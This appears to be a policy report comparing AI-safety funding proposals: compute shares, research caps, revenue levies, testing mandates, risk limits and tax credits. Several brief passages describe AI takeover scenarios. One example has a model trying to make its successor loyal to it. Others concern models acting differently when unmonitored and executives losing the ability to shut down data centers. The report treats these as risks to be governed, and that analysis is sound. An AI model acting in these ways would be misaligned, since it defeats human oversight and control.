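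When the rule ends, a company could immediately move its 700,000 customer chips back to research, which could cause a sudden leap in AI progress. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns of a larger version of this danger under the international plan, where unused algorithms and spare compute would pile up and a country that broke the agreement could exploit them. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a leap is possible but is less concerned about it at home, where it expects any slowdown to be short.

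The industry's position on compute shares is unclear. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter, whose full text appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. But the letter's only request is for tools, and it doesn't mention compute shares or compulsory publication. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what slowing the frontier would mean in practice, and that it is easier to support the general idea than to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for it.

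### A cap on capability research

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed a different arrangement. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies first report regularly how they use their compute and have independent auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any rule to slow AI development needs this step, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored machines. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) add a cap on capability research, for example 15 percent of compute. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent disaster without further measures.

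A cap would not require companies to do any safety research. They could move all the compute it frees to paying customers. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, capability research falls from 64 percent of compute to 19 percent, and the customers' share rises from 19 percent to 51 percent. Research on everything other than capabilities, which includes safety, grows from 4 percent to 11 percent, less than half of the 25 percent in the August example.

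The cap also depends on telling the two kinds of research apart. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have companies log every job so that each can be classified as capability research or something else, and they offer guidance on where to draw the line. The August proposal turned to publication in the expectation that a regulator would find that line very hard to draw.

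A required share could also rise with the capabilities of AI models. In a forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) calls for a safety share of 25 percent by the time models score 205 on the Epoch index, with higher shares after that. ptd concedes that this is not enough, but thinks companies might agree to it, unlike the AI Futures Project's limits on research. GPT-6 Astra, which ptd treats as the strongest public model at the time of the Binance theft in October 2026, scored 169.

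## A levy on developers that pays for independent research

A levy would collect money from developers and pass it, through the government or a common fund, to universities, non-profit groups and public institutes. Under a spending floor or a reserved share of compute, by contrast, a developer's managers would still choose most of the safety projects and employ most of the researchers.

### Reasons to pay outsiders

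Researchers who depend on a company for money have a reason to go easy on it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many of the groups that test AI models are small, so they can easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. Their staff may also own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job at one. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and looked away when signs of fraud appeared.

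The comparison fits testing better than it fits research in general, because a tester judges one company's product, while a study of how models learn to deceive people may not name any company. But general findings can be unwelcome to companies too. A company researcher who discovers that a common training method makes models less honest has found a fault in her employer's products as well as its rivals', and she needs permission to publish it, which a university researcher with a grant usually doesn't.

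Some safety research also benefits companies that did not pay for it. If a developer spends $50 million on a reliable way to find backdoors and publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to do the work. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) expect that, for the same reason, no single company will fully fund testing tools, standards and incident-reporting systems. A levy makes every large developer contribute, and the fund can choose projects for their value to the whole industry.

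### A chip tax, tax penalties and a pooled fund

The Stanford economist Charles Jones ended a conference talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used for AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. Gilson (2026) repeats the idea and notes that Jones does not fully describe the policies he has in mind. Jones does not appear to have proposed a rate, a way of collecting the tax or a body to spend it. His research estimates that society should spend at least 1 percent of American GDP on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe.

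A chip tax would also make the race between developers more expensive for all of them, at least in the country that imposed it. But a tax of a few percent would mainly raise revenue, since it would hardly slow companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing.

Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, would fund public safety research with penalties on companies that break safety standards. Their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, combines these escalating penalties with tax rewards for safety research and for buying safe products, according to the abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*. In a review of the draft, Narotzki explains that the penalties would include surcharges for preventable risks, and that companies whose systems caused serious failures would have to repay earlier tax benefits. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's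 *Racing to Safety* (2026), which appears to be the published version, keeps the repayment rule.

Penalties are a fair way to make careless companies pay, but a poor way to fund research. If they deter companies from breaking the standards, the fund receives almost nothing. If they do not, much of the money arrives after the accidents that the research might have prevented. The government would also need an accepted safety standard before it could penalize anyone, and Narotzki lists the lack of one among the scheme's main difficulties. A flat levy on every large developer would raise money each year without any finding of fault.

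Koivula and Tlaie's plan is the most detailed about who would control the money. Frontier developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it by expanding its existing safety fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million for the largest companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that developers could not hire lenient ones, and would move assessors to a different company after a set period.

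The plan is voluntary, and it covers tests of existing models rather than research into new methods. A legislature could make the payments compulsory and widen their purpose while keeping the plan's most useful feature, which is that the companies that pay do not choose who receives the money.

### What to charge the levy on

A legislature can use a levy to discourage an activity or to raise money. Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax meant to discourage harm should fall as close as possible to the harmful activity, while profits or revenue make a more natural base for funding oversight. The table compares five possible bases. The second column is the least certain, because companies can often pass a tax on to someone else.

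| Base | Who probably ends up paying | How companies could avoid it | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip buyers and their customers, or the chipmaker when supply is tight | Install chips abroad, or buy them before the levy starts | Building computing capacity for any purpose |
| Compute hours | Developers and their customers | Move work abroad, or into their own data centers if only rentals count | Training, inference and safety experiments alike |
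| Tokens sold | Customers | Run downloaded models on their own machines | Using AI, but not training it |
| AI revenue | Customers and investors | Sell through affiliates, or bundle AI with other products | Selling AI, but not developing it in secret |
| Research spending | Mostly investors | Report research as production | All research, including safety research unless exempt |

A levy on chips is fairly simple to collect because few companies make advanced ones. But it misses the chips that developers already own, so it gives those developers an advantage over newcomers. A levy on compute hours covers those chips too. Faivre and Cen warn that if it applied only to rented computing, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centers. Taxing internal use would prevent this. But companies pay no hourly price to use their own machines, so the levy couldn't be a percentage of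 the price. It would have to be a fixed amount per hour, adjusted for chip speed.

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers bill many customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax to offset the economic damage from automation, not to fund safety research. The tax would be a percentage of the bill, for example 10 cents on $1 of tokens, and cloud companies would check the developers' counts. They would exempt businesses that buy AI as an input to their own products, which would leave little to tax at a developer that sells mostly to other companies. A token levy would also miss internal use, so a developer could run thousands of copies of its best model to speed up its own research and owe nothing.

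A levy on revenue would also miss internal use, but companies already report their revenue and auditors already check it. For some developers, the two bases largely overlap. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Google is a harder case because it puts AI into products, such as search, that earn money from advertising.

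A 2026 House bill combines the two bases to limit avoidance. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe the greater of 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its AI revenue, including certain transactions with affiliated companies. The token charge would be larger only if a company's tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, perhaps because it gave many of them away.

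Research spending is the weakest of the five bases for a levy. Taxing it again raises the question of whether large training runs count as research, and works against the tax credits that governments already give for research. Exempting safety research would require a definition of it, whereas with a levy on anything else, the people who award the grants can decide what counts as safety research.

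If the purpose is to pay for research, revenue looks like the best base for the levy. It is hard to hide, and measuring it doesn't require defining compute or research. Its main weakness is that it would miss developers with no sales, although a law could add a minimum charge for any company that trains a very large model.

### Whether to tax compute at all

Some economists think a levy on chips or compute is among the worst taxes a government could choose. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), published on the blog Economic Forces, Brian Albrecht starts from a standard result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government should tax final consumption, not the inputs to production. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises the cost of all of them. Data centers are also capital, and Albrecht argues that taxing capital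 leads investors to build less of it, which eventually lowers wages. He adds that companies could relabel their compute to escape a narrow definition, that a broad definition would cover everything with a processor, and that training would move to Canada or the Gulf states.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) takes AI's threat to tax revenue more seriously, but it also distinguishes final AI services from investment in productive capital. Albrecht quotes its comparison of a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* draws on the same distinction. By contrast, the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation".

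This dispute is mostly about taxes large enough to slow automation or to pay everyone an income, and the objections are weaker when the rate is low. Albrecht himself notes that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 1 percent levy would cause about one-hundredth of the loss of a 10 percent levy. He also argues that a compute tax would raise too little, but he means too little to fund a universal basic income, which would cost far more than safety research.

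His argument about inputs also applies to revenue. Much AI revenue comes from businesses that use AI to make something else, so a levy on all of it would tax an input. Exempting those sales would be more efficient but would remove much of the base. At a rate of 1 percent, the efficiency loss is probably small enough to accept for the sake of a simple rule. The stronger reasons to tax revenue rather than compute are that revenue would be harder for companies to move abroad and easier for officials to measure.

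Albrecht also assumes that compute does no harm that a tax should correct. He suggests that its side effects may even be beneficial, which would justify a subsidy, though he is skeptical of using side effects to argue for either a tax or a subsidy. Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among the harms that developers impose on other people, but they regard its size as inherently speculative. A government could not calculate the correct rate for a tax on that risk, but it could more easily decide how much research it wanted and set a rate that would pay for that research.

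### What 1 percent would raise

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). A 1 percent levy on that revenue would have raised $170 million, twice what the Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI receive in a year. At the same pace, the levy would raise $680 million a year.

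| Source of money | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent levy on Anthropic, at its third-quarter pace | $680 million |
| CAISI, including half of its two-year loan | About $15 million |
| CAISI, as the Institute for Progress recommends | $84 million |
| All AI work at NIST, fiscal year 2026 | At least $55 million |
| UK AI Security Institute, with its new money spread over four years | About $120 million |

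The levy on one developer could therefore raise more than twice the total of these public budgets, and its competitors would pay it too. Faivre and Cen report that NIST requested $73 million for AI in fiscal year 2027. The levy on Anthropic would raise that much in about six weeks.

The income would be erratic, though. MarketWatch puts Anthropic's growth over the year at 1,127 percent, so the same levy would have raised only about $14 million in the third quarter of 2025. To give research groups a steady budget, the fund could save part of its income in good years. Alternatively, the legislature could fix the total, say $300 million a year, and divide it among developers in proportion to their revenue.

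Finding enough good projects would be hard at first. The $680 million is about a hundred times the UK institute's £5 million program of outside grants. Experiments on large models could use a lot of the money, but much of that spending would go back to AI companies and cloud providers to pay for compute and the use of models.

Anthropic also had a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it had swung back to an operating loss. A levy on profits would therefore have raised nothing. A levy on revenue is due even when a company loses money, so for now Anthropic's investors would probably bear much of it. They could afford to, since the company has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, about a hundred times the levy. Koivula and Tlaie's rate of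 0.05 percent would raise only $35 million from that $70 billion.

### Keeping the money for safety research

A legislature can spend tax revenue on anything unless the law reserves it for a particular use. Such reservations are common. American fuel taxes pay for highways, for example, and Britain uses part of a levy on gambling companies for research into gambling harm. But reserved money can replace existing funding instead of adding to it. If a levy raised $100 million for safety research and Congress then cancelled the $55 million it gives NIST for AI, the field would gain at most $45 million. Philanthropists might also decide their grants were no longer needed.

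One remedy is to require that existing funding continue. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has proposed a tax credit only for developers that spend more on the relevant research than they did the year before. Congress could similarly collect the levy only while its own research appropriations held steady, although a later Congress could repeal that condition.

Who controls the fund matters as much as its size. A fund inside the government would be exposed to the kind of interference CAISI experienced in 2026. An independent non-profit would have more protection from politicians, but its industry advisers might steer grants away from awkward subjects. Faivre and Cen warn that companies would also lobby for a narrow tax base or generous exemptions.

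The prominent American proposals of 2026 would tax AI companies, but none appears to reserve money for safety research. The House bill would pay for jobs in areas such as housing construction, child care and elder care, and its tax rates would rise with unemployment. Osmonbekov reports that Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren want new taxes that would help workers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the government tax revenue from model use at 3 percent and redistribute the proceeds. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take half the shares of large AI companies and place them in a public fund. Each year Congress could spend about 5 percent of the fund's value on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care, education and housing.

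Sanders's bill could still affect safety spending indirectly. A commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors to each company's board, and it would have to promote public safety, among other goals. Those directors could press a company to spend more on safety, even at the expense of other shareholders.

The bills also give legislators a starting point, because they define what would be taxed and which companies would pay. If all of Anthropic's revenue counted, the House bill's 3 percent would raise about $2 billion a year from the company at its current rate of revenue. Reserving a tenth of that for safety research would provide $200 million, more than CAISI and the UK institute receive together. But researchers would have to compete for the money with job programs that many more voters want.

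### Access to frontier models

Money alone would not let outsiders study the most advanced systems. They can do some research on models that anyone can download, such as developing methods to inspect a model's inner workings. But they would need a company's cooperation to test whether its unreleased model behaves differently when given signs that it is not being monitored, and the levy would not require the company to help.

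Koivula and Tlaie suggest that assessors work inside secure computing environments, where they could test a model without being able to steal it. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These arrangements would reduce the risk of theft but would not settle what researchers may publish. METR's experience with redactions suggests that a company that shares more will also want to keep more confidential, which would leave outsiders with less of the freedom that makes them worth funding.

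A levy would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access, but in the United States the levy could be much easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Senate rules bar provisions with only an incidental effect on the budget from reconciliation, which would probably exclude a right of access. Congress could end up funding researchers who have no legal right to see the models. A lower rate for developers that grant access might avoid this problem, since it would change how much tax they owe.

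## The case for testing rules, risk limits or tax credits instead

A spending floor, a reserved share of compute and a levy all determine how much goes into safety research, but not how safe a company's models are. Under a rule requiring developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, a developer could comply and still release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Another that spent 2 percent would break the rule even if it sold only small models that can do little damage.

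Spending rules also give companies little reason to economize. If a developer finds a way to control its models at half the cost, it must still spend the same share on safety research, whereas a rule that requires safe models would let it keep the savings. Aviation regulators take the latter approach when they certify aircraft and let Boeing decide how much safety research that takes.

Few people who propose testing rules, risk limits or tax credits argue directly against spending mandates, and some would support both. But their proposals are the main alternatives to a mandate.

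### Independent testing and minimum standards

Anthropic (2026) proposed mandatory independent testing in a legislative framework published in June. The rules would apply to any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Every six months, it would publish a report on the remaining risk. An independent evaluator with access to the full report and the company's most capable models would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

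Under the framework, if the risk of a catastrophe is significant, a government agency could fine the company, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court, and could also forbid it to act on its own estimate of the risk.

Because that last safeguard would give the evaluators' findings great weight, companies would have a strong reason to look for lenient evaluators. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Such a fund would resemble the one Koivula and Tlaie propose, so a testing rule might need a small levy of its own.

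In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of frontier models, which he compares to airplanes. But he warns against rigid requirements. In his experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not covered. Such problems are much harder to fix in a law than in a company's own policy.

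This is a good argument against a statute that lists which kinds of safety research count. It is weaker against a law that only sets a minimum level of spending, because researchers can change topics as they learn more. It also applies to Anthropic's list of four dangers, which the company expects governments may need to revise.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from August 2026, would give the government more of the work. A regulator would set minimum standards for each company's safety framework and could not reduce the level of protection from one review to the next. Government examiners would test models and inspect the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private firms could take over some of this work later, if enough competent ones appeared. The rules would also cover models that companies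 use only internally. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a dangerous activity at once, but their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

Under the blueprint, a company that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the regulator to require more of everyone at the next review. That would spread good methods, but a company might hesitate to demonstrate an expensive safeguard that it would then have to keep using.

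All of these rules need a capable tester. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would have CAISI evaluate frontier models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing, and CAISI has about $15 million a year. A government that prefers testing rules to spending mandates still has to fund the testing.

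### A duty of care

Senators have discussed a looser rule. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the rule would give developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decision in court. A few days later, Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, added that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test its products, though it was unclear what would count as reasonable.

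A vague standard has an advantage in a field that changes quickly, because a precaution nobody knew about in 2026 may be obvious by 2028. Courts could also treat a very small safety budget as evidence of carelessness without Congress having to choose a percentage. But companies would not know in advance how much was enough, and a court might settle the question only after an accident.

Making it easier for victims to sue would have similar effects. A House Democrat released a draft bill in October that would do this, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it could pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company is worth.

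None of these rules is close to becoming federal law. An executive order asks companies to provide early access to their models voluntarily (Quartz, 2026). President Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, and Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month. Ted Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee, said it could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Critics of spending mandates are therefore comparing one set of untried proposals with another.

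### A monthly limit on risk

Under the House's FRONTIER Act, independent verifiers would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A dangerous model could pass that test if the company promised large enough benefits.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best rule in principle would have the government cap the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may create in a month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

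In the group's example, the assessors consider the period between the full automation of coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take over. The assessors think regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread across three companies and 18 months, a 40 percent risk is roughly 1 percent per company per month, compared with about 2.5 percent at full speed.

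The group acknowledges that a 1 percent monthly risk of permanently disempowering humanity is an enormous risk to allow. It equals about 14 in a million per hour, some 14,000 times the maximum chance of catastrophic failure that American aviation rules permit, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

A monthly limit also allows the total risk to grow with time. If a slower pace extended the dangerous period to 30 months and all three companies used their full allowance, the total risk would be about 60 percent. A government that wanted to keep the total at 40 percent would have to lower the monthly limit as the period grew longer.

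The AI Futures Project ranks a risk limit above compute shares, partly because a constant share causes most of its delay early, when AI is less dangerous, and partly because slowing down often does not fix a company's problem. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make the next model loyal to it. A compute share would not stop the company from using that model. Under a risk limit, the assessors' risk estimate would rise sharply, and the company would have to withdraw the model or fix the problem. The limit would also reward precautions that spending rules miss, such as choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can follow, or giving a particular employee the power to withdraw a model. A company with good evidence that its models were safe could move faster.

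The same flexibility makes the rule easier to corrupt, because bias in an assessor's judgment is very hard to prove. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.3, 0.6 and 3 percent. The average is 1.3 percent, which is over the limit. If the company persuades the most worried assessor to accept 2 percent, the average falls to 0.97 percent and the company passes. As a precaution, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the bill's own auditors remained independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

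Assessors would also need better methods. METR's report on risks at AI companies contains no numerical estimates, and a risk limit cannot work without them. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project leans towards using an early sign, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data center. By the time a late sign appeared, such as a billion deaths, governments might have lost the power to intervene.

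The group's concern about long-run research is the most relevant to spending mandates. A monthly limit on risk rewards work that reduces risk soon. A three-year project on how models acquire their goals doesn't lower next month's risk estimate, so a company could cancel it without penalty.

### A tax credit for additional research

A government could also pay companies to do more safety research instead of ordering them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25 percent tax credit for developers that spend more on such research than they did the year before. They would have to publish their findings, except for sensitive details, and maintain a published policy on how they manage risk. The credit would last ten years and cover eight areas, including alignment, security, bias, data privacy and how people work with AI. That breadth would give companies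 considerable scope to relabel other work as safety research.

ARI expects the credit to make it cheaper for companies to resist commercial pressure. It also meant the proposal to suit the politics of the time. When ARI began promoting it to Republicans in March 2025, Axios reported that they had almost no interest in new AI regulation and would probably accept a financial incentive more readily. That advantage has shrunk, since by September 2026 Senate Republican leaders were negotiating over binding rules.

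A company has to spend more than it did the previous year to qualify for the credit, but it is unclear from the proposal whether the credit then applies only to the increase or to everything the company spends. The table shows how much the credit would be worth under each reading for a developer that spent $400 million last year.

| Safety spending this year | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all safety spending |
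|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $401 million | $250,000 | $100.25 million |
| $500 million | $25 million | $125 million |

Under the second reading, the developer would receive $100 million for spending one more million, so a legislature should choose the first.

Even then, the moving baseline weakens the incentive. Suppose the developer already plans to spend $500 million this year and $600 million next year. It collects $25 million each year for research it would have funded anyway. If it spends an extra $50 million this year only, it collects $37.5 million now and $12.5 million next year, so its two-year total is still $50 million. It gains only if it raises its spending permanently, and then it receives 25 percent of the increase once, while the extra research costs it $50 million every year. A fixed baseline would solve this problem, but in such a fast-growing industry most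 companies would soon exceed it even without the credit.

A credit is also worth little to a company that owes no tax. ARI's proposal does not mention refunds, and a loss-making developer such as Anthropic probably could not use an ordinary credit now.

A 25 percent credit would also be too small to bring about the large increases that Bengio and colleagues want. A developer with a research budget of $10 billion that now spends $500 million on safety would need to spend another $2.83 billion to bring safety to one-third of the budget. The credit would return about $710 million of that in the first year and nothing afterwards if spending stayed level. A tax credit could encourage a company that already wants to do more safety research, but it is a poor substitute for a mandate when companies are unwilling.

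### Competition with China

Another objection is that any rule binding only American companies helps their Chinese rivals. It is most serious if AI will decide military power. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, giving up a lead could be a grave mistake, even for a good reason.

How much a mandate would slow American companies depends on its size. Suppose that a developer devotes 5 percent of its research compute to safety and the rest to capabilities, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes. A 10 percent floor would slow capability research by less than 3 percent, or about ten days a year. A one-third floor would slow it by 16 percent, or about two months a year. If the American lead is four to eight months and China keeps up its present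 pace, the one-third floor would erase the lead in two to four years.

The AI Futures Project argues that China probably would not keep up that pace, because its companies would have less to copy or steal if American progress slowed. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from a foreign state, so if they race to build very powerful AI, China could obtain the same systems almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security might increase the American lead. China might also adopt similar rules for its own reasons.

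The United States could also try to extend its lead in other ways. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls on exports of AI chips and the machines that make them, better protection against theft, and measures to prevent the copying of American models. It wants the longer lead partly to give the country more time to manage the risks of automated AI research.

These replies are convincing for a modest spending floor but much less so for a rule that takes away most of a company's research compute. The objection also applies to testing rules, because a developer whose model the government has blocked may lose customers to a Chinese competitor. It hardly applies to a tax credit or a levy of 1 percent of revenue.

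### Whether the risks are too speculative

Some critics doubt that governments should make companies spend billions on dangers that may never appear. Even the Institute for Progress, which favors preparing for automated AI research, finds the risks of such research hard to evaluate on existing evidence and calls some speculative. The harm from slowing AI is easier to imagine, since better models could speed up economic growth and the search for new medicines.

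Part of the answer is that some of the dangers have already appeared. The Institute for Progress cites recent security incidents at AI companies as evidence that developers already struggle to monitor and control new models. Amodei once shared some of the critics' doubts. While the form of the risks was unclear, he supported only laws requiring companies to disclose what they were doing, because he feared stricter ones would miss the real dangers. He now thinks the evidence justifies binding rules.

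Uncertainty about the risks is also a better argument against restrictions than against research, because research can help establish whether a risk is real. If it turns out not to be, a government can repeal the mandate. The money and researchers' time already spent would be lost, but some of the work, such as methods for making models more reliable, would still be useful.

The Institute for Progress suggests that the government identify the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move resources from that work to safety research or to serving customers. A spending floor could work the same way, costing companies nothing until they crossed the threshold. But the safety research would start later than Bengio and colleagues want.

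### Combining a spending floor with rules about results

The AI Futures Project treats its proposals largely as stages. A government would start with simpler rules, such as compute shares, and work towards a risk limit as it became able to administer one well.

There is also a case for combining safety tests with a spending floor, because they encourage different research. A company that must pass a safety test has a strong reason to fund work that will help its next model pass, but much less reason to fund work that may matter in three years or to develop a harder test that its own models might fail. A spending floor would provide money for such projects, though it could not make the company choose them. Tests would discourage the company from spending the required money on useless studies, since it would need some of the results. If the tests were strict, the floor could be fairly low and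 apply only to long-run research.

ARI's blueprint would give regulators some of the information they need to set a floor. Each quarter, developers would report the share of compute that AI systems use for autonomous work in several categories of research. One category is safety, evaluation and oversight, and developers would also have to publish summaries for it. The filings would not cover all safety research, but a legislature could extend them before deciding whether to require a minimum.

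A spending floor could conflict with a duty of care in court. A company that had met the floor might argue that it had therefore taken reasonable steps, even if it had ignored an obvious danger. Anthropic and ARI both propose that complying with their proposed rules should not protect a company from liability under other laws. A law that combined a spending floor with a duty of care would need a similar provision.

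## Whether developers underfund safety research without a mandate

A spending floor is useful only if developers would otherwise do too little safety research. A company underinvests, in the economic sense, when it turns down research whose benefits to everyone affected would exceed its cost. The size of its budget doesn't show whether it is underinvesting, because a small budget would be right if there were few useful projects, and a large one could still leave valuable work undone.

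### The economic argument

The argument that developers underfund safety research starts from the claim that most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Rivals can copy a published method, and even a secret one helps competitors and the public if it prevents a catastrophe. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, therefore describes such research as a positive externality, a benefit to others that the company can't charge for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have the least reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If someone uses a model to make fake intimate images, for instance, the victims suffer most of the harm.

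The company, however, pays the full cost of its researchers and chips. These two conditions would be enough to cause underinvestment, as they do in much basic science.

Competition gives developers a third reason to underfund safety research. Compute that a company uses for safety can't improve its next model, and the company may lose customers if it delays a release for more testing. If one company cuts its safety work to get ahead, its rivals have more reason to cut theirs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this formally in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model as a race to the bottom in which each competitor chooses a level of safety between zero and one, and more safety means slower development.

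Any of the premises could be false in practice. Customers might pay more for a safe model, or a company might expect to bear most of the damage itself. A company far ahead of its rivals could also slow down without losing its lead.

### A model in which companies divide their compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, offer a model that is close to the choice a spending floor would regulate. Each company buys compute at a given price and divides it between safety and performance. Two formulas determine what it gets:

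performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how quickly results grow with compute. The exponent θ measures the "safety tax", which is how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is zero, a more capable model is no harder to make safe, and if θ is negative, capability and safety improve together.

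A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, so two companies with equal performance each have a 50 percent chance. Safety is measured as the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster. A safety level of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. In the basic version of the model, any company can cause a disaster, which eliminates the prize and imposes a further loss on every company.

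Suppose two identical companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each would lose another $100 billion in a disaster. One of them could spend $2 billion on research that lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. It has an even chance of winning the prize, so it has $150 billion at stake, and the research is worth $1.5 billion to it. The research is worth the same amount to its rival. Neither company will pay for the research alone, even though it is worth $3 billion to the two of them together, which is more than it costs.

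Suppose the company could instead spend the $2 billion on performance and raise its chance of winning from 50 to 53 percent. If the chance of avoiding disaster is 90 percent, the better odds of winning are worth $2.7 billion to the company, so it spends the money. Its rival loses $2.7 billion, and the two companies together are $2 billion poorer.

The gap widens with more companies, because each of ten identical companies would count only a tenth of the industry's benefit from safety. None would count losses to anyone outside the industry.

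The result changes if only the winner can cause a disaster. A company's safety work then matters only if it wins, when it has the whole prize to lose. With the same figures, the company would count two-thirds of the industry's benefit from that work instead of half. If the companies lost nothing but the prize in a disaster, it would count the whole benefit. Underinvestment from the industry's point of view would then come only from the race for performance, which would do little damage if θ were low. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the safety tax may be small for self-driving cars, because few people would buy a car that drove well but crashed often.

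The paper focuses on changes in the price of compute. For identical companies, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α divided by β. Suppose α and β are both one-half, so the threshold is 1, and a company doubles its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 against disaster improve to about 10.7 to 1. If θ is 1.5, they worsen to about 7.6 to 1, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety research removes. A levy on compute would therefore make AI safer if θ is 1.5 and more dangerous if it is 0.5, before counting any research the levy paid for.

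Subsidizing one company can also backfire. A modest subsidy to a slightly more careful company can push its rival to cut corners on safety, although a very large subsidy lets its recipient win comfortably and spend heavily on safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, concludes that subsidies would probably work better if they depended on what companies do, such as passing a safety audit. A spending floor also depends on what companies do, but the model doesn't test one.

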